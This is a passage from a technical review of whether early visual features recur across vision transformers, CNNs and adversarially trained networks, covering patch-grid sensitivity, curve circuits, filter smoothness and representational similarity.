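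Because the test takes the highest response across patches at each angle, a feature that responded to the wrong angle at even one patch would have a broader tuning curve. A narrow peak is therefore fairly strong evidence of selectivity, but the test can't show how generally the feature works.

A stricter test would slide the same arc across all 256 offsets and report the average and lowest responses as well as the highest. It should also test the whole family of features together, because one might detect an upper-left arc in the middle of a patch and another the same arc split by a boundary. The family could then tolerate shifts even if no single feature does. Cadena and colleagues found that single units in ResNet-50 also tolerate shifts poorly, so CNNs would need the same test. Unlike a vision transformer, though, a CNN applies the same unit again a few pixels away.

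### What the patch grid changes

A corner detector in the first layer of the supervised ViT responds to L-shaped corners only when they line up well with the patch grid. If a patch boundary splits the corner, the detector does not respond. A CNN's corner detector would normally still respond, but at a neighbouring position.

So this kind of feature recurs in ViTs, but it behaves differently when the image moves. The researchers conclude that early representations are more "patch-wise" in ViTs than in CNNs, though they also think the two may process images by similar mechanisms. They describe only one such corner detector, so it is unclear how many early features have this limitation. The network as a whole may still recognise the divided corner, because other features could respond to the pieces and attention could join them later.

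Some of the patch grid's influence reaches the output. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, ran images through DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 with the grid in four positions, half a patch apart. Ercan then realigned the four outputs, averaged them and compared the result with the usual single pass, without retraining the models.

| Task and measure | Model | One grid | Average of four grids |
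|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling each pixel (overlap with correct regions, %) | DINOv2 | 43.8 | 45.2 |
| Labelling each pixel (overlap with correct regions, %) | DINOv3 | 48.8 | 49.6 |
| Matching points between images (accuracy, %) | DINOv2 | 24.4 | 28.2 |
| Matching points between images (accuracy, %) | DINOv3 | 39.0 | 40.0 |

Most of these gains are small, and averaging several predictions often helps for reasons unrelated to the grid. On street scenes, a single pass scored 52.9, averaging over four ordinary whole-pixel shifts scored 53.2, and averaging over the four grid positions scored 53.5. Ordinary shifts also move the image relative to the grid, so this control doesn't fully isolate the grid's effect. The results suggest that grid position has a measurable but modest effect on the output. A first-layer feature can be far more sensitive to grid position than the output is.

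Ercan notes that most CNNs are also sensitive to small shifts, because they reduce the resolution between layers. A transformer need not be this sensitive. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a model redesigned with a different type of attention and components that prevent aliasing. It was about 99% consistent when images were shifted by fractions of a pixel, wrapping around at the edges. It was also competitive at classifying images, though it needed more computation. The standard ViT's design therefore explains the patch-bound corner detector better than the requirements of image recognition do.

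### Whether the same circuit builds the curves

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also traces how the ViT computes curves. The researchers estimated the importance of a connection from an earlier feature u to a later feature d as

importance(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the quantity to explain, here the response of a curve feature, and u′ is the typical value of u. The product estimates how much m would change, by way of d, if u returned to its typical value. They kept the most important features at each layer and worked back towards the input.

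A fourth-layer feature that detects upper arcs is built from simpler features in the same order as curves in InceptionV1. Colour contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a simpler curve detector, and lines and curves together feed the upper-arc detector. The researchers found similar circuits for curve features in DINOv2 and CLIP, so the order does not seem to depend on one set of labels.

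To keep the circuits readable, however, they averaged every feature over all the patches and left out the attention heads. If i and j are patches, the importance they report is a sum over all pairs:

total importance = Σ_i Σ_j importance(u_i → d_j)

The averaged circuit counts a line next to the curve and a line on the opposite side of the image toward the same total. A curve detector depends on where along the arc each line falls, so the averaged circuit shows which features matter but not how the network arranges them.

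A ViT could combine lines into a curve in at least two ways. Its feed-forward layers could combine several lines within one patch, or attention could collect pieces of the arc from neighbouring patches, which would be closer to what a CNN does. Reporting the terms with i = j separately would distinguish the two. If those terms made up nearly all of the total, the curve detector would be confined to a patch, as the corner detector seems to be.

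One example hints that vision transformers detect larger curves in later layers. In the circuit for recognising a Granny Smith apple, the main features in layers 0 to 5 respond to green, and detectors for a round shape appear only at layer 6. An apple's outline usually crosses many patches, so the network may need several rounds of attention to join it up, long after it has detectors for small arcs. But this circuit shows only the three most important features per layer for a single image, so it may omit earlier shape features.

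The method did well in broader tests. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the selected features accounted for 94% of the supervised ViT's output, compared with 30% for randomly chosen features. For DINOv2 and CLIP, the selected features accounted for 85% and 82%. Removing one misleading feature for each of seven classes, such as graffiti for freight cars, also made the classifier rely less on those features, with almost no loss of accuracy. These tests concern whole classifications, and the graffiti feature is in a late layer, so they don't test the curve circuit.

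The sequence from contrast to line to curve features recurs, which is more than one might expect from such different architectures. The evidence for the strongest version of the claim, that the same circuit recurs, is incomplete because the study averaged away the spatial weights needed to test it. A ViT version of Cammarata and colleagues' hand-built curve detectors would also have to specify the attention.

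### Convolutional first layers and patch size

If overlap and locality shape early features, adding a few convolutions at the start should make a ViT more like a CNN. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried this in 2020 with hybrids that fed a ResNet's output into a transformer. Strongly local attention heads were less common in the hybrids. The researchers suggest that local heads in an ordinary ViT may serve a similar function to early convolutions, making these heads less necessary in a network that already has the convolutions.

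In 2021, Xiao and colleagues made a smaller change, replacing the patch projection with a stack of about five convolutions. Most were three pixels wide with overlapping windows, and the stack reduced the image to the same 14 by 14 grid. They also removed one transformer block to keep computation the same. The new models learned faster, were less sensitive to training settings and gained about one to two percentage points on ImageNet, so forcing the early layers to be local did not seem to limit them.

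Adding more convolution did not bring further gains. Xiao and colleagues note that an earlier hybrid with 40 convolutional layers was no better than an ordinary ViT. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also found that their hybrids' small advantage disappeared in larger models. An ordinary ViT's early processing can thus differ from a CNN's with little loss of accuracy. This is weak evidence against the idea that good solutions are scarce, at least for the first few layers. But neither study compared the features themselves, and a ViT with convolutions at the start might have curve detectors that work across the whole image.

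Changing the patch size also varies the constraint. Mohan and colleagues compared two OpenCLIP models of the same size, one with 16-pixel patches and the other with 32-pixel patches. In both models, the strength with which orientation organised responses changed in almost the same way across the layers. This suggests that sensitivity to orientation doesn't depend much on patch size, though the finest gratings differed between the models because Mohan and colleagues tied them to the patch width.

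Curves might behave differently. The ten-pixel arc fits inside a 16-pixel patch at 19% of offsets and inside a 32-pixel patch at 52%. If a ViT's early curve detectors are confined to single patches, larger patches should make them miss fewer small arcs. With 8-pixel patches the arc would never fit, and the network would have to use attention to detect it. Training otherwise identical ViTs with different patch sizes and testing them with arcs at every offset would show whether the curve detectors move to later layers as the patches shrink.

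## What adversarial training does to early features

Adversarial training can change a network's early features even when its architecture and labels stay the same. First-layer filters tend to be smoother in robust CNNs trained on large photographs than in standard CNNs. In many robust CNNs trained on small images, much of the first layer computes simple brightness thresholds instead. How far this counts against the universality claim depends on whether a robust network has different features or the same features with different settings.

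### The min-max objective

The min-max objective of adversarial training comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). For each image, an attacker looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the error, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average of these worst-case errors. With ε = 0, this is standard training.

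Researchers mainly measure the size of δ with the L2 norm or the L∞ norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the whole permitted change in a few pixels. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, so an attacker can alter every pixel by up to ε.

Nobody can find the worst change to an image exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters the image in small steps that raise the error and returns to the nearest permitted image whenever a step exceeds the limit. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The changes it found were far apart but raised the error to very similar levels, which suggests that much worse ones are rare or at least hard to find.

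### Why robust filters should be smooth

For a single filter with weights w, a perturbation can shift the output by at most

ε · √(Σ w²) under an L2 bound, or ε · Σ |w| under an L∞ bound

so large weights are a liability. The following illustration is not a published result, but it shows why fine detail should suffer most. Suppose image patches vary along some component with standard deviation λ, and a filter has to turn that variation into an output of typical size 1. Its weight on the component must be 1/λ.

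| λ | Weight needed | Shift from a perturbation of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

In photographs, smooth components have a large variance λ and fine components a small one. Equal perturbations to the two can therefore change the smooth component's output by a tenth of its usual value and the fine component's by ten times its usual value. A first layer that whitens images amplifies weak components in this way, so adversarial training should work against whitening, and filters that lose their finest components become smoother.

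This argument is only rough, because later layers might cancel some of the damage, and a network might keep a fragile component that is unusually useful for telling classes apart.

### Smoother filters in three CNNs

In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared standard and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They trained the robust versions with seven PGD steps per image and an L2 bound of 3. A perturbation at this bound, spread evenly over a 224×224 image with values from 0 to 1, changes each value by about 0.008, or two brightness levels out of 255.

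| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Accuracy on adversarial images (%) | Mean total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 56.5 | 0.2 | 110.2 |
| AlexNet, robust | 39.8 | 22.3 | 63.6 |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 69.8 | 0.1 | 36.5 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 43.6 | 31.2 | 22.8 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1 | 0.4 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 57.9 | 36.1 | 20.0 |

Total variation measures how rough a filter is by adding up the differences between neighbouring weights. In its simplest form it is

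TV(w) = Σ ( |w(i + 1, j) − w(i, j)| + |w(i, j + 1) − w(i, j)| )

Chen and colleagues conclude that robust filters are much smoother on average, but in ResNet-50 the mean rose by 9%. The means cover all the main convolutional layers, so they are weak evidence about early vision in particular. In the first layer alone, the robust filters were smoother in all three networks.

Another drawback of total variation is that halving every weight halves it without making the pattern any smoother. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues found smaller first-layer weights in robust versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50 (*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, 2019), so some of the fall in total variation may reflect smaller weights rather than smoother patterns. A noise test by Chen and colleagues is more convincing. When they added random noise to the images, the first-layer outputs of the standard AlexNet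 became rougher, while those of the robust AlexNet hardly changed. Shrinking all the weights equally would have left the noise just as large relative to the signal.

Rank correlation was used to find each standard AlexNet filter's closest match in the robust network. One pair correlated at 0.93, and another at only 0.36. The robust filters were less diverse and less colourful, with many black-and-white edge detectors where the standard network had coloured ones. Close matches are good evidence that some filters recur in both networks. But several standard filters can share the same closest match, so this method might not reveal that part of a filter family is missing from the robust network.

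The robust networks may have smooth filters simply because they learned less. According to Chowers and Weiss's formula, smooth components dominate a first layer early in training, so an undertrained network should have smooth filters. Itazuri and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. They used a milder attack, and their robust ResNet-50 lost only about four points of accuracy on ordinary images (from 75.8% to 71.5%). Its first-layer weights were still weaker than a standard network's, and its deeper layers responded to larger structures.

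In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) used an underfitted ResNet-18 trained on ordinary images as a control. They gave photographs new textures and tested each network on those whose originals it had classified correctly. The underfitted network got 9.8% right, compared with 19.8% for a robust network with similar accuracy on ordinary images. Poor fit therefore doesn't explain the change in behaviour, but this test measured only outputs, and none of these studies ran the same control on first-layer filters.

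### Smoothness without robustness

Smooth filters account for only a small part of robustness. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) also found smoother first-layer filters in robust networks, then smoothed a standard network's filters by mixing each weight with its eight neighbours. With the strongest smoothing, accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training did better on both, with 40.3% under attack and 70.7% on ordinary images.

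*Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) examined ConvMixer, a CNN that filters each channel separately. Its filters were already smooth after standard training, yet networks with random spatial filters resisted adversarial attacks better than networks with learned ones. Smoothing the random filters made the networks even more robust. The researchers conclude that something other than roughness must make the learned filters fragile.

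Adversarial training tends to produce smooth filters, but smooth filters don't reliably indicate that a network is robust. Two networks could have nearly identical first layers and still differ greatly in how easily an attacker can fool them.

### More simple detectors, mostly in later layers

To find out what individual units detect, Chen and colleagues used Network Dissection, a method that compares a unit's activity with images in which people have outlined about 1,400 concepts. The concepts fall into six categories: objects, parts, scenes, textures, colours and materials. For each unit and concept, the method calculates

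IoU = area where the unit's active region and the concept overlap / area that either one covers

and labels the unit with the concept that has the highest score. A perfect dog detector would be active on every outlined dog and nowhere else, and score 1.

The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. The robust AlexNet had 117% more colour detectors but only 7% more texture detectors, and 28% fewer object detectors. Object detectors also shifted from complicated objects towards simple ones; the robust AlexNet had 40 more units for sky and 12 more for ceilings, but 30 fewer for dogs and 13 fewer for cats.

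Chen and colleagues note that the increases in colour and texture detectors with adversarial training are often larger in higher layers. In AlexNet, the gap in object and colour detectors between robust and standard networks widened with depth and was largest in the last two of the five convolutional layers. These differences probably reflect a robust network continuing to compute simple features at depths where a standard network detects objects, rather than a large change in early vision.

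The labels are also too coarse to identify early features. Network Dissection has no category for single lines or curves, so it can label an edge detector in the first layer "striped". It labelled one AlexNet unit "spiralled" with an IoU of only 0.057. Removing single units also showed that texture detectors help the network recognise shapes, so a label doesn't show what a unit is for.

### Thresholds in place of edges

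The clearest loss of early features comes from much simpler images. Mądry and colleagues inspected two robust networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each network used only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters, and each of those filters had a single weight that was not zero. The output at each position was

max(0, αx − β)

where x is the brightness of one pixel. If α = 1, no perturbation of size ε can push a pixel darker than β − ε over the threshold. This suits digits because their pixels are nearly all black or white. When the researchers tried to build these changes into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD could still fool it on every test image.

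Thresholds also appear in networks trained on small photographs. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared 71 robust models, spanning 13 architectures, with standard models of the same architectures. The standard models had the usual variety of first-layer filters, but almost all the robust models had many that only added up the colours at one position. Such a filter acts as a threshold once the network sets negative sums to zero. The comparison excluded the first layers of the ImageNet models, whose filters were larger than three pixels, so this result covers only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

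The choice of norm may partly explain why the filters differ between studies. Under an L2 bound of ε, a perturbation can shift the output of a filter that averages nine pixels, with weights of 1/9, by up to ε/3, and that of a filter with a single weight of 1 by up to ε. Spreading out the weights therefore makes the filter more robust. Under an L∞ bound, the maximum shift is ε for both filters, so spreading out the weights doesn't help. Both sets of threshold filters come from L∞ training, while Chen and colleagues used an L2 bound. But the norm can't be the whole explanation, because Itazuri and colleagues trained on ImageNet with an L∞ bound and reported weaker filters rather than thresholds. Image size, filter size and attack strength probably matter as well.

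Gavrikov and Keuper also found that robust filters are more diverse. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, but the two studies looked at different layers. Chen and colleagues described the first layer, while Gavrikov and Keuper pooled 3×3 filters from throughout each network, and many of the deepest filters in the standard networks were near-copies of a simple blur. The principal components of the pooled filters were almost the same in robust and standard models, but the first component accounted for 67% of the variance in standard filters and less in robust ones.

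The unusual first layer no longer stood out in the statistics once Gavrikov and Keuper included the second layer's filters. But they compared weights, not what the units respond to, so this does not show that edge detectors had moved to the second layer, as they did when Lindsey and colleagues trained networks with a narrow layer.

### The same features with different settings

Tuning curves are a better way to tell a new feature from an adjusted one. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) tested standard and robust ResNets on Gabor patches with ten orientations, ten spatial frequencies and ten phases. In each network, they took the layer that best predicted recordings from a macaque's primary visual cortex (V1) and measured each unit's preferred spatial frequency.

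Standard and robust networks both had units tuned to a range of spatial frequencies. The robust networks had fewer units that preferred the highest frequencies, though they still had many. Kong and colleagues scored how closely each network's distribution of preferred frequencies matched the macaque's. With adversarial training, the score rose from 0.763 to 0.817 in ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 in ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 increase is smaller than the standard deviation across repeated tests, which was between 0.03 and 0.04, and that network had also trained against much weaker attacks. The robust networks seem to have the same family of features as the standard ones, shifted toward lower frequencies.

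In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue that adversarial training cleans up a small part of each existing feature, rather than adding or removing features. In their theory, standard training leaves every unit with its main feature plus a "dense mixture" of tiny amounts of all the others. An ordinary image contains few features, so the mixture hardly affects the output, but an attacker can change the output by adding a little of every feature at once.

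For example, suppose there are 10,000 orthogonal features, and a unit has a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0.005 on each of the others. An image of length 1 with 25 active features, each of strength 0.2 and random sign, would typically change the unit's output by about 0.005 through the small weights. A perturbation a fifth as long as the image, aimed along the small weights, would change the output by 0.1, which is half the unit's response to its own feature at strength 0.2. Yet if the small weights were removed, the new weights would still have a correlation of 0.89 with the old ones, so the unit would look nearly the same.

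Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer networks and artificial data, and report the same pattern in AlexNet and ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. For most units, the weights before and after adversarial training were highly correlated. But in this comparison, adversarial training started from the standard network's weights, which made each unit more likely to stay the same. A ResNet-34 trained adversarially from random weights was about equally robust (42.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 42.2%), but it may not have learned the same features.

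In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a related explanation of adversarial examples based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. An attacker can disturb one feature by slightly activating many others that overlap with it. In toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, adversarial training reduced the overlap but left its overall geometry very similar.

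Gorton and Lewis also trained SAEs on four stages of ResNet-18s with different levels of robustness. The more robust the network, the better the SAEs reconstructed its activity for a given number of active features. They take this as a sign of less superposition, and could not think of another change that would lower the error. But Kong and colleagues found that the activity of robust networks varies along somewhat fewer dimensions, which could make it easier to reconstruct even if the features overlap just as much.

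If superposition falls, comparing single units would exaggerate the effect of adversarial training. A unit that responded to both a curve and a patch of fur might now respond only to the curve, even though the network represented both features throughout. Matching SAE directions between a standard and a robust network would be a fairer comparison.

### Robust vision transformers

Robust ViTs show the largest changes at the start of the network. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied versions of CLIP that had undergone adversarial fine-tuning, which is adversarial training applied to an already trained model. The patch embedding filters had shifted toward low frequencies, as in Chen and colleagues' CNNs. Measured by CKA, the first block of the robust models resembled no layer of standard CLIP, whose own first block was closest to the robust models' third to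 sixth blocks. Nie and colleagues conclude that ordinary low-level features form later in a robust ViT.

The replacement experiment suggests more continuity. Putting only the robust model's patch embedding into standard CLIP raised accuracy under attack on the Caltech-256 photographs from 0 to 55.0%, and adding the attention step of the robust model's first block raised it to 80.7%. This is like stitching without a connector, because the layers above could use an embedding they had never trained with. The embedding's outputs must therefore have kept roughly their old meaning, which is much more likely when a model is fine-tuned from the same weights than when two networks are trained separately.

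The attention step's output now barely depended on the image. Its output for a blank white picture had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its output for 500 random pictures, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP. This might also explain the low CKA scores, if they come from the class token. That token receives image information only through attention, so a nearly constant attention output would make the first block look unlike everything else, even if the patches still represented ordinary edges.

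Nie and colleagues made standard CLIP more robust without retraining it. They blurred the input slightly and, in the usual version of the method, replaced the output of the first attention step with a fixed one. Average accuracy across 16 datasets rose from 0 to 48.4% under attack and fell from 69.8% to 66.2% on ordinary images. CLIP can evidently do without most of the features that its first attention step normally computes.

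It is less clear whether fine detail is the main weakness of ViTs in general. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that adversarial examples work through middle and high frequencies in CNNs but through low and middle frequencies in ViTs, so smoothing should protect a ViT less than a CNN. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), Gao, Agarwal and colleagues found almost no change in SAE features after fine-tuning a ViT. However, they trained it on blurred or noisy images, not worst-case perturbations, and examined only the penultimate layer.

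### Consequences for the universality claim

For networks trained on large photographs, the evidence suggests that adversarial training preserves the families of early features but changes their parameters. The weakest universality claim still holds, because robust networks have edge detectors. The claim that complete families are universal is less secure, since a family may lose the features that detect the finest detail or respond most to colour.

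The universality claim about circuits could fail even where the features look familiar. For example, a robust network with few units for fine texture would have to build high-low frequency detectors differently or do without them. Curve detectors might be less affected because a smooth filter can still detect a strong line. Researchers could test this by repeating Cammarata and colleagues' curve tests on a robust GoogLeNet. If the units still responded to curves but combing vanished, that would suggest that adversarial training removes combing and that combing isn't essential to the feature.

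The thresholds are harder to reconcile with universality. If these networks have no edge detectors in any layer, then even the weakest version of universality holds only for some combinations of images and training. Handwritten digits are an extreme case, but CIFAR-10 contains ordinary photographs, and standard networks trained on it do learn edge filters.

Adversarial training changed the filters while the architecture and labels stayed the same, which fits the view that early features recur because networks are trained on similar images in similar ways. This doesn't rule out the view that they recur because the task has few solutions, since adversarial training also makes the task harder, and a harder task may have different solutions.

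## Whether robust networks resemble one another more than standard ones

Adversarial training makes a network's early features differ from a standard network's, an apparent failure of universality, but robust networks of different architectures could still share much the same features. Each training regime, meaning a combination of training images and objective, would then have its own universal set. Two studies from 2022 support this idea, and a 2025 re-examination confirms part of it. However, most of the evidence comes from the end of the network, far from the early layers that detect edges and curves.

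### Images that keep only what a network uses

*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) argued that the usual comparisons overestimate similarity because different features often occur in the same photograph. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gave the example of one network that detects cats' ears and another that detects cats' tails. Most photographs that show a cat's ears also show its tail, so CKA rates the networks as similar. *Zoom In* raised the same problem with fur and dogs.

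Their remedy is representation inversion. A researcher picks a target image t, such as a cat, and a seed image s from another class, such as a toucan. Gradient descent then alters the seed until the network's penultimate layer responds to it almost as it does to the cat:

inverted image = the x that minimises ‖Rep(x) − Rep(t)‖, searching from x = s

If the network uses only tails to recognise cats, the search should produce a toucan with a cat's tail but not a cat's ears, because adding ears would not affect the network's response. A second network that relies on ears will therefore not respond to the image as it would to a cat.

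Jones and colleagues compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet. The average CKA between them was 0.67 on ordinary images and much lower on inverted ones. As they made one architecture more robust, its similarity to every other architecture increased, however robust the other was. They concluded that robust networks tend toward a universal set of representations regardless of architecture. Jones calls this a "modified universality hypothesis", in which diverse architectures converge if training constrains them enough. The few-solutions view predicts this result if adversarial training makes the task harder.

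### Shared invariances on small photographs

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, developed a similar measure at the same time. An invariance is a change to the image that leaves a network's response the same. For each image in a set X, they started from random pixels and searched for a second image that network A represents almost identically. They then measured whether network B also treats the new set, X′, like the old one:

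STIR(B | A) = average of CKA(B(X), B(X′))

STIR compares two sets of responses from B, whereas ordinary CKA compares A's responses with B's. STIR is also asymmetric. For example, a network that gave the same output for every image would share all of A's invariances, but A would not share all of that network's invariances.

They first compared pairs of ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, using the penultimate layer:

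| Pair | CKA on ordinary images | STIR in the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard networks | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 |
| Two robust networks | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 |
| One robust, one standard | 0.536 | 0.509 and 0.405 |

On ordinary photographs, the two robust networks resembled each other slightly less than the two standard ones did. The robust pair was much more alike than the standard pair only on the altered images. In the mixed pair, the STIR score was higher when the standard network was tested on images matched to the robust one. Jones and colleagues also found an asymmetric overlap between robust and standard networks. One explanation is that standard networks respond to most of what robust networks use, plus many fragile details that robust networks don't use.

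Nanda and colleagues also compared networks layer by layer. Between two standard ResNet18s or two standard VGG16s, shared invariance was high in the initial layers and declined with depth. After adversarial training, it was high throughout. They found a similar pattern when they trained one ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100, and adversarial training raised shared invariance at all layers.

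High STIR scores in early layers are weak evidence of shared features, for the same reason that low stitching penalties are. Even a random early layer preserves most of an image, so two images that it represents similarly must be nearly identical, and almost any other network would also respond to them similarly.

Differences in training method also limit how similar robust networks become. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet18s with standard adversarial training and with two variants, TRADES and MART, which balance accuracy and robustness differently. The networks were about equally accurate on ordinary and adversarial images, but most pairs shared only moderate invariance, with scores around 0.5. If each method leads to its own set of features, universality among networks trained with one method is a much narrower claim than universality among all robust networks.

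### What held up in 2025

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the modified hypothesis on more datasets and with more measures. They used seven CNN architectures on ImageNet, including ResNets, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161, and the same seven or close variants on CIFAR-10. They used four on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. They trained the networks with L2 bounds from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0 to 3 on the other two datasets, and compared only networks with the same bound.

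Besides CKA, they used the Procrustes method, a measure of topology, and the overlap between nearest neighbours. For the last of these, they found the ten images that each network represents most like a given image, then calculated

overlap = number of neighbours in both lists / number in either list

If two networks share six of their ten neighbours, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. CKA can be high even when this local overlap is low, because CKA depends mostly on broad differences between images.

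The results for the penultimate layer depended on the images:

| Training images | Similarity on ordinary images as robustness increases | Similarity on inverted images as robustness increases |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rises by all four measures | Rises |
| ImageNet100 | Significant trend only for neighbour overlap | Rises |
| CIFAR-10 | Significant trend only for neighbour overlap | Rises |

So the 2022 result was not an artefact of CKA, whose weaknesses are well known, but it did not hold for ordinary images from every dataset. Similarity was high at every level of robustness on ImageNet100 but not on CIFAR-10.

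The CIFAR-10 exception is more convincing than the ImageNet100 one. The ImageNet100 comparison could easily miss a trend, because four architectures give only six pairs at each level of robustness. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with the strongest attack had accuracies from 57% to 86% on ordinary images, so some of their differences may come from poor training. But Nanda and colleagues' ResNet18s, which differed only in seed, also did not become more similar on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

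### Similar representations, different answers

Klabunde and colleagues found that as robustness increased, two networks put a smaller share of ordinary images in the same class but agreed more often on inverted images. The result on ordinary images counts against universality in a strict sense, under which robust networks should also give the same answers.

Lower accuracy explains some of the fall, since networks that make more mistakes have more opportunities to disagree. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of comparison methods, describes a correction for this. If the networks have error rates e₁ and e₂, their disagreement must lie between |e₁ − e₂| and the smaller of e₁ + e₂ and 1. The corrected score is

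corrected disagreement = (observed − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

On ImageNet, the standard ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 had error rates of 24.2% and 22.6%. With the strongest adversarial training, these rose to 37.2% and 33.9%. Suppose the standard pair disagreed on 25% of images and the robust pair on 30%. Corrected for error rates, the disagreement scores would be 0.52 for the standard pair and 0.39 for the robust pair, so the robust pair would disagree more before the correction but less after it.

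Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that agreement rose relative to the possible range. They give this little weight because the lower limit would be reached only if the networks almost never made mistakes on the same images, which is unlikely. They also note that the observed agreement was well below its upper limit, so the networks could have agreed more despite their lower accuracy.

They then checked whether the disagreement arose because robust networks' representations were less similar for the disputed images than for most others. Three of the four measures gave slightly higher similarity for the disputed images. The fourth, neighbour overlap, was lower, but by less than one neighbour.

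Klabunde and colleagues then tested the role of the classifier, the final layer that turns the representation into a class. They replaced it in the robust networks with a new linear layer and trained only that layer on ImageNet for 30 epochs. The retrained networks were less accurate and less robust, but they agreed with one another more often than either the original robust networks or the standard ones did. The exceptions were pairs that included ResNet-18, which performed poorly.

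Their explanation is that a network's lower layers settle first, so the classifier gets stable input only late in training and doesn't have time to converge. The experiment shows that similar answers are possible, but it doesn't show that this explanation is correct. The new classifiers apparently learned from ordinary images and the original ones from adversarial images, so the change of objective could also explain the improvement. Training new classifiers on adversarial images would distinguish between the two explanations.

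### Evidence from early layers

None of the results about different answers concern early vision, and most of the results about representations don't either. Jones et al. and Klabunde et al. measured the penultimate layer. Nanda et al. measured early layers, but only between networks with the same architecture. When they compared ResNets with VGGs, they used the penultimate layer, and again found that adversarial training increased shared invariance.

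Cianfarani and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, compared robust and standard networks layer by layer on CIFAR-10 and two small subsets of ImageNet. Early layers settled within the first few epochs and seemed to play similar roles in both kinds of network. Training with different limits on the adversarial perturbation also led to similar representations. This suggests that robust and standard training do not require separate universal sets of early features, at least by a measure that compares whole layers. The result is compatible with the smoother first-layer filters found in robust CNNs, because two layers can group images similarly even when their filters are quite different.

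Klabunde and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Feather and colleagues on metamers, which are different images that a network represents alike. Other networks with the same architecture could recognise metamers made for early layers, and adversarial training improved this transfer. As with STIR, the transfer in early layers is weak evidence of shared features.

Gavrikov and Keuper found brightness thresholds in robust CIFAR networks of many architectures, which is the most direct evidence that an early feature recurs within one training regime. Robust ImageNet networks tend to have smooth edge filters instead, so any universal set of robust early features would have to be specific to the training images as well as the objective.

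### Losing the same details

Robust networks might look alike because they discard the same information, not because they learn more of the same features. A small example shows how this could raise CKA. Suppose two networks each have a unit for coarse structure and a unit for fine detail. Their coarse units are identical, with variance 1. Their fine units have variance v and are uncorrelated with each other and with the coarse units. Then

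CKA = 1 / (1 + v²)

If v = 1, CKA is 0.5. If adversarial training reduces v to 0.1, CKA rises to 0.99, even though the coarse units have not changed.

The inverted images support the same conclusion. In the examples Klabunde and colleagues show for VGG-16 and DenseNet-161, the inverted image looks almost exactly like the seed when a standard network is the reference. It is in effect an adversarial example, and a second network may not respond to the tiny changes in it, even if both networks have the same edge and curve detectors.

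Tiny changes to an image have little effect on a robust network, so the search that produces an inverted image has to add something visible. In one example, it adds the fins and texture of a fish. Other networks can detect these features too, so similarity on inverted images should rise with robustness almost automatically. This explains why the trend is more consistent on inverted images than on ordinary ones.

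*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior* (2019) reports that the representations of robust networks are approximately invertible, unlike those of standard networks. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion*, Teterwak and colleagues (2021) trained a model to reconstruct ImageNet pictures from a robust network's outputs, and it could also reconstruct pictures from other datasets without retraining. The information that robust networks all discard is therefore more likely to be faint detail than visible content.

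A shared loss of detail cannot be the whole explanation either. Standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART all protect against small perturbations, so networks trained with them should discard much the same details, yet most pairs shared only moderate invariance. Nanda and colleagues also searched for images that one robust ResNet18 represented almost identically to the original but that a second robust ResNet18 represented as differently as possible. With these images, STIR fell from about 0.94 to below 0.1. Even networks trained by the same method evidently differ in some of their invariances.

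### A test on early features

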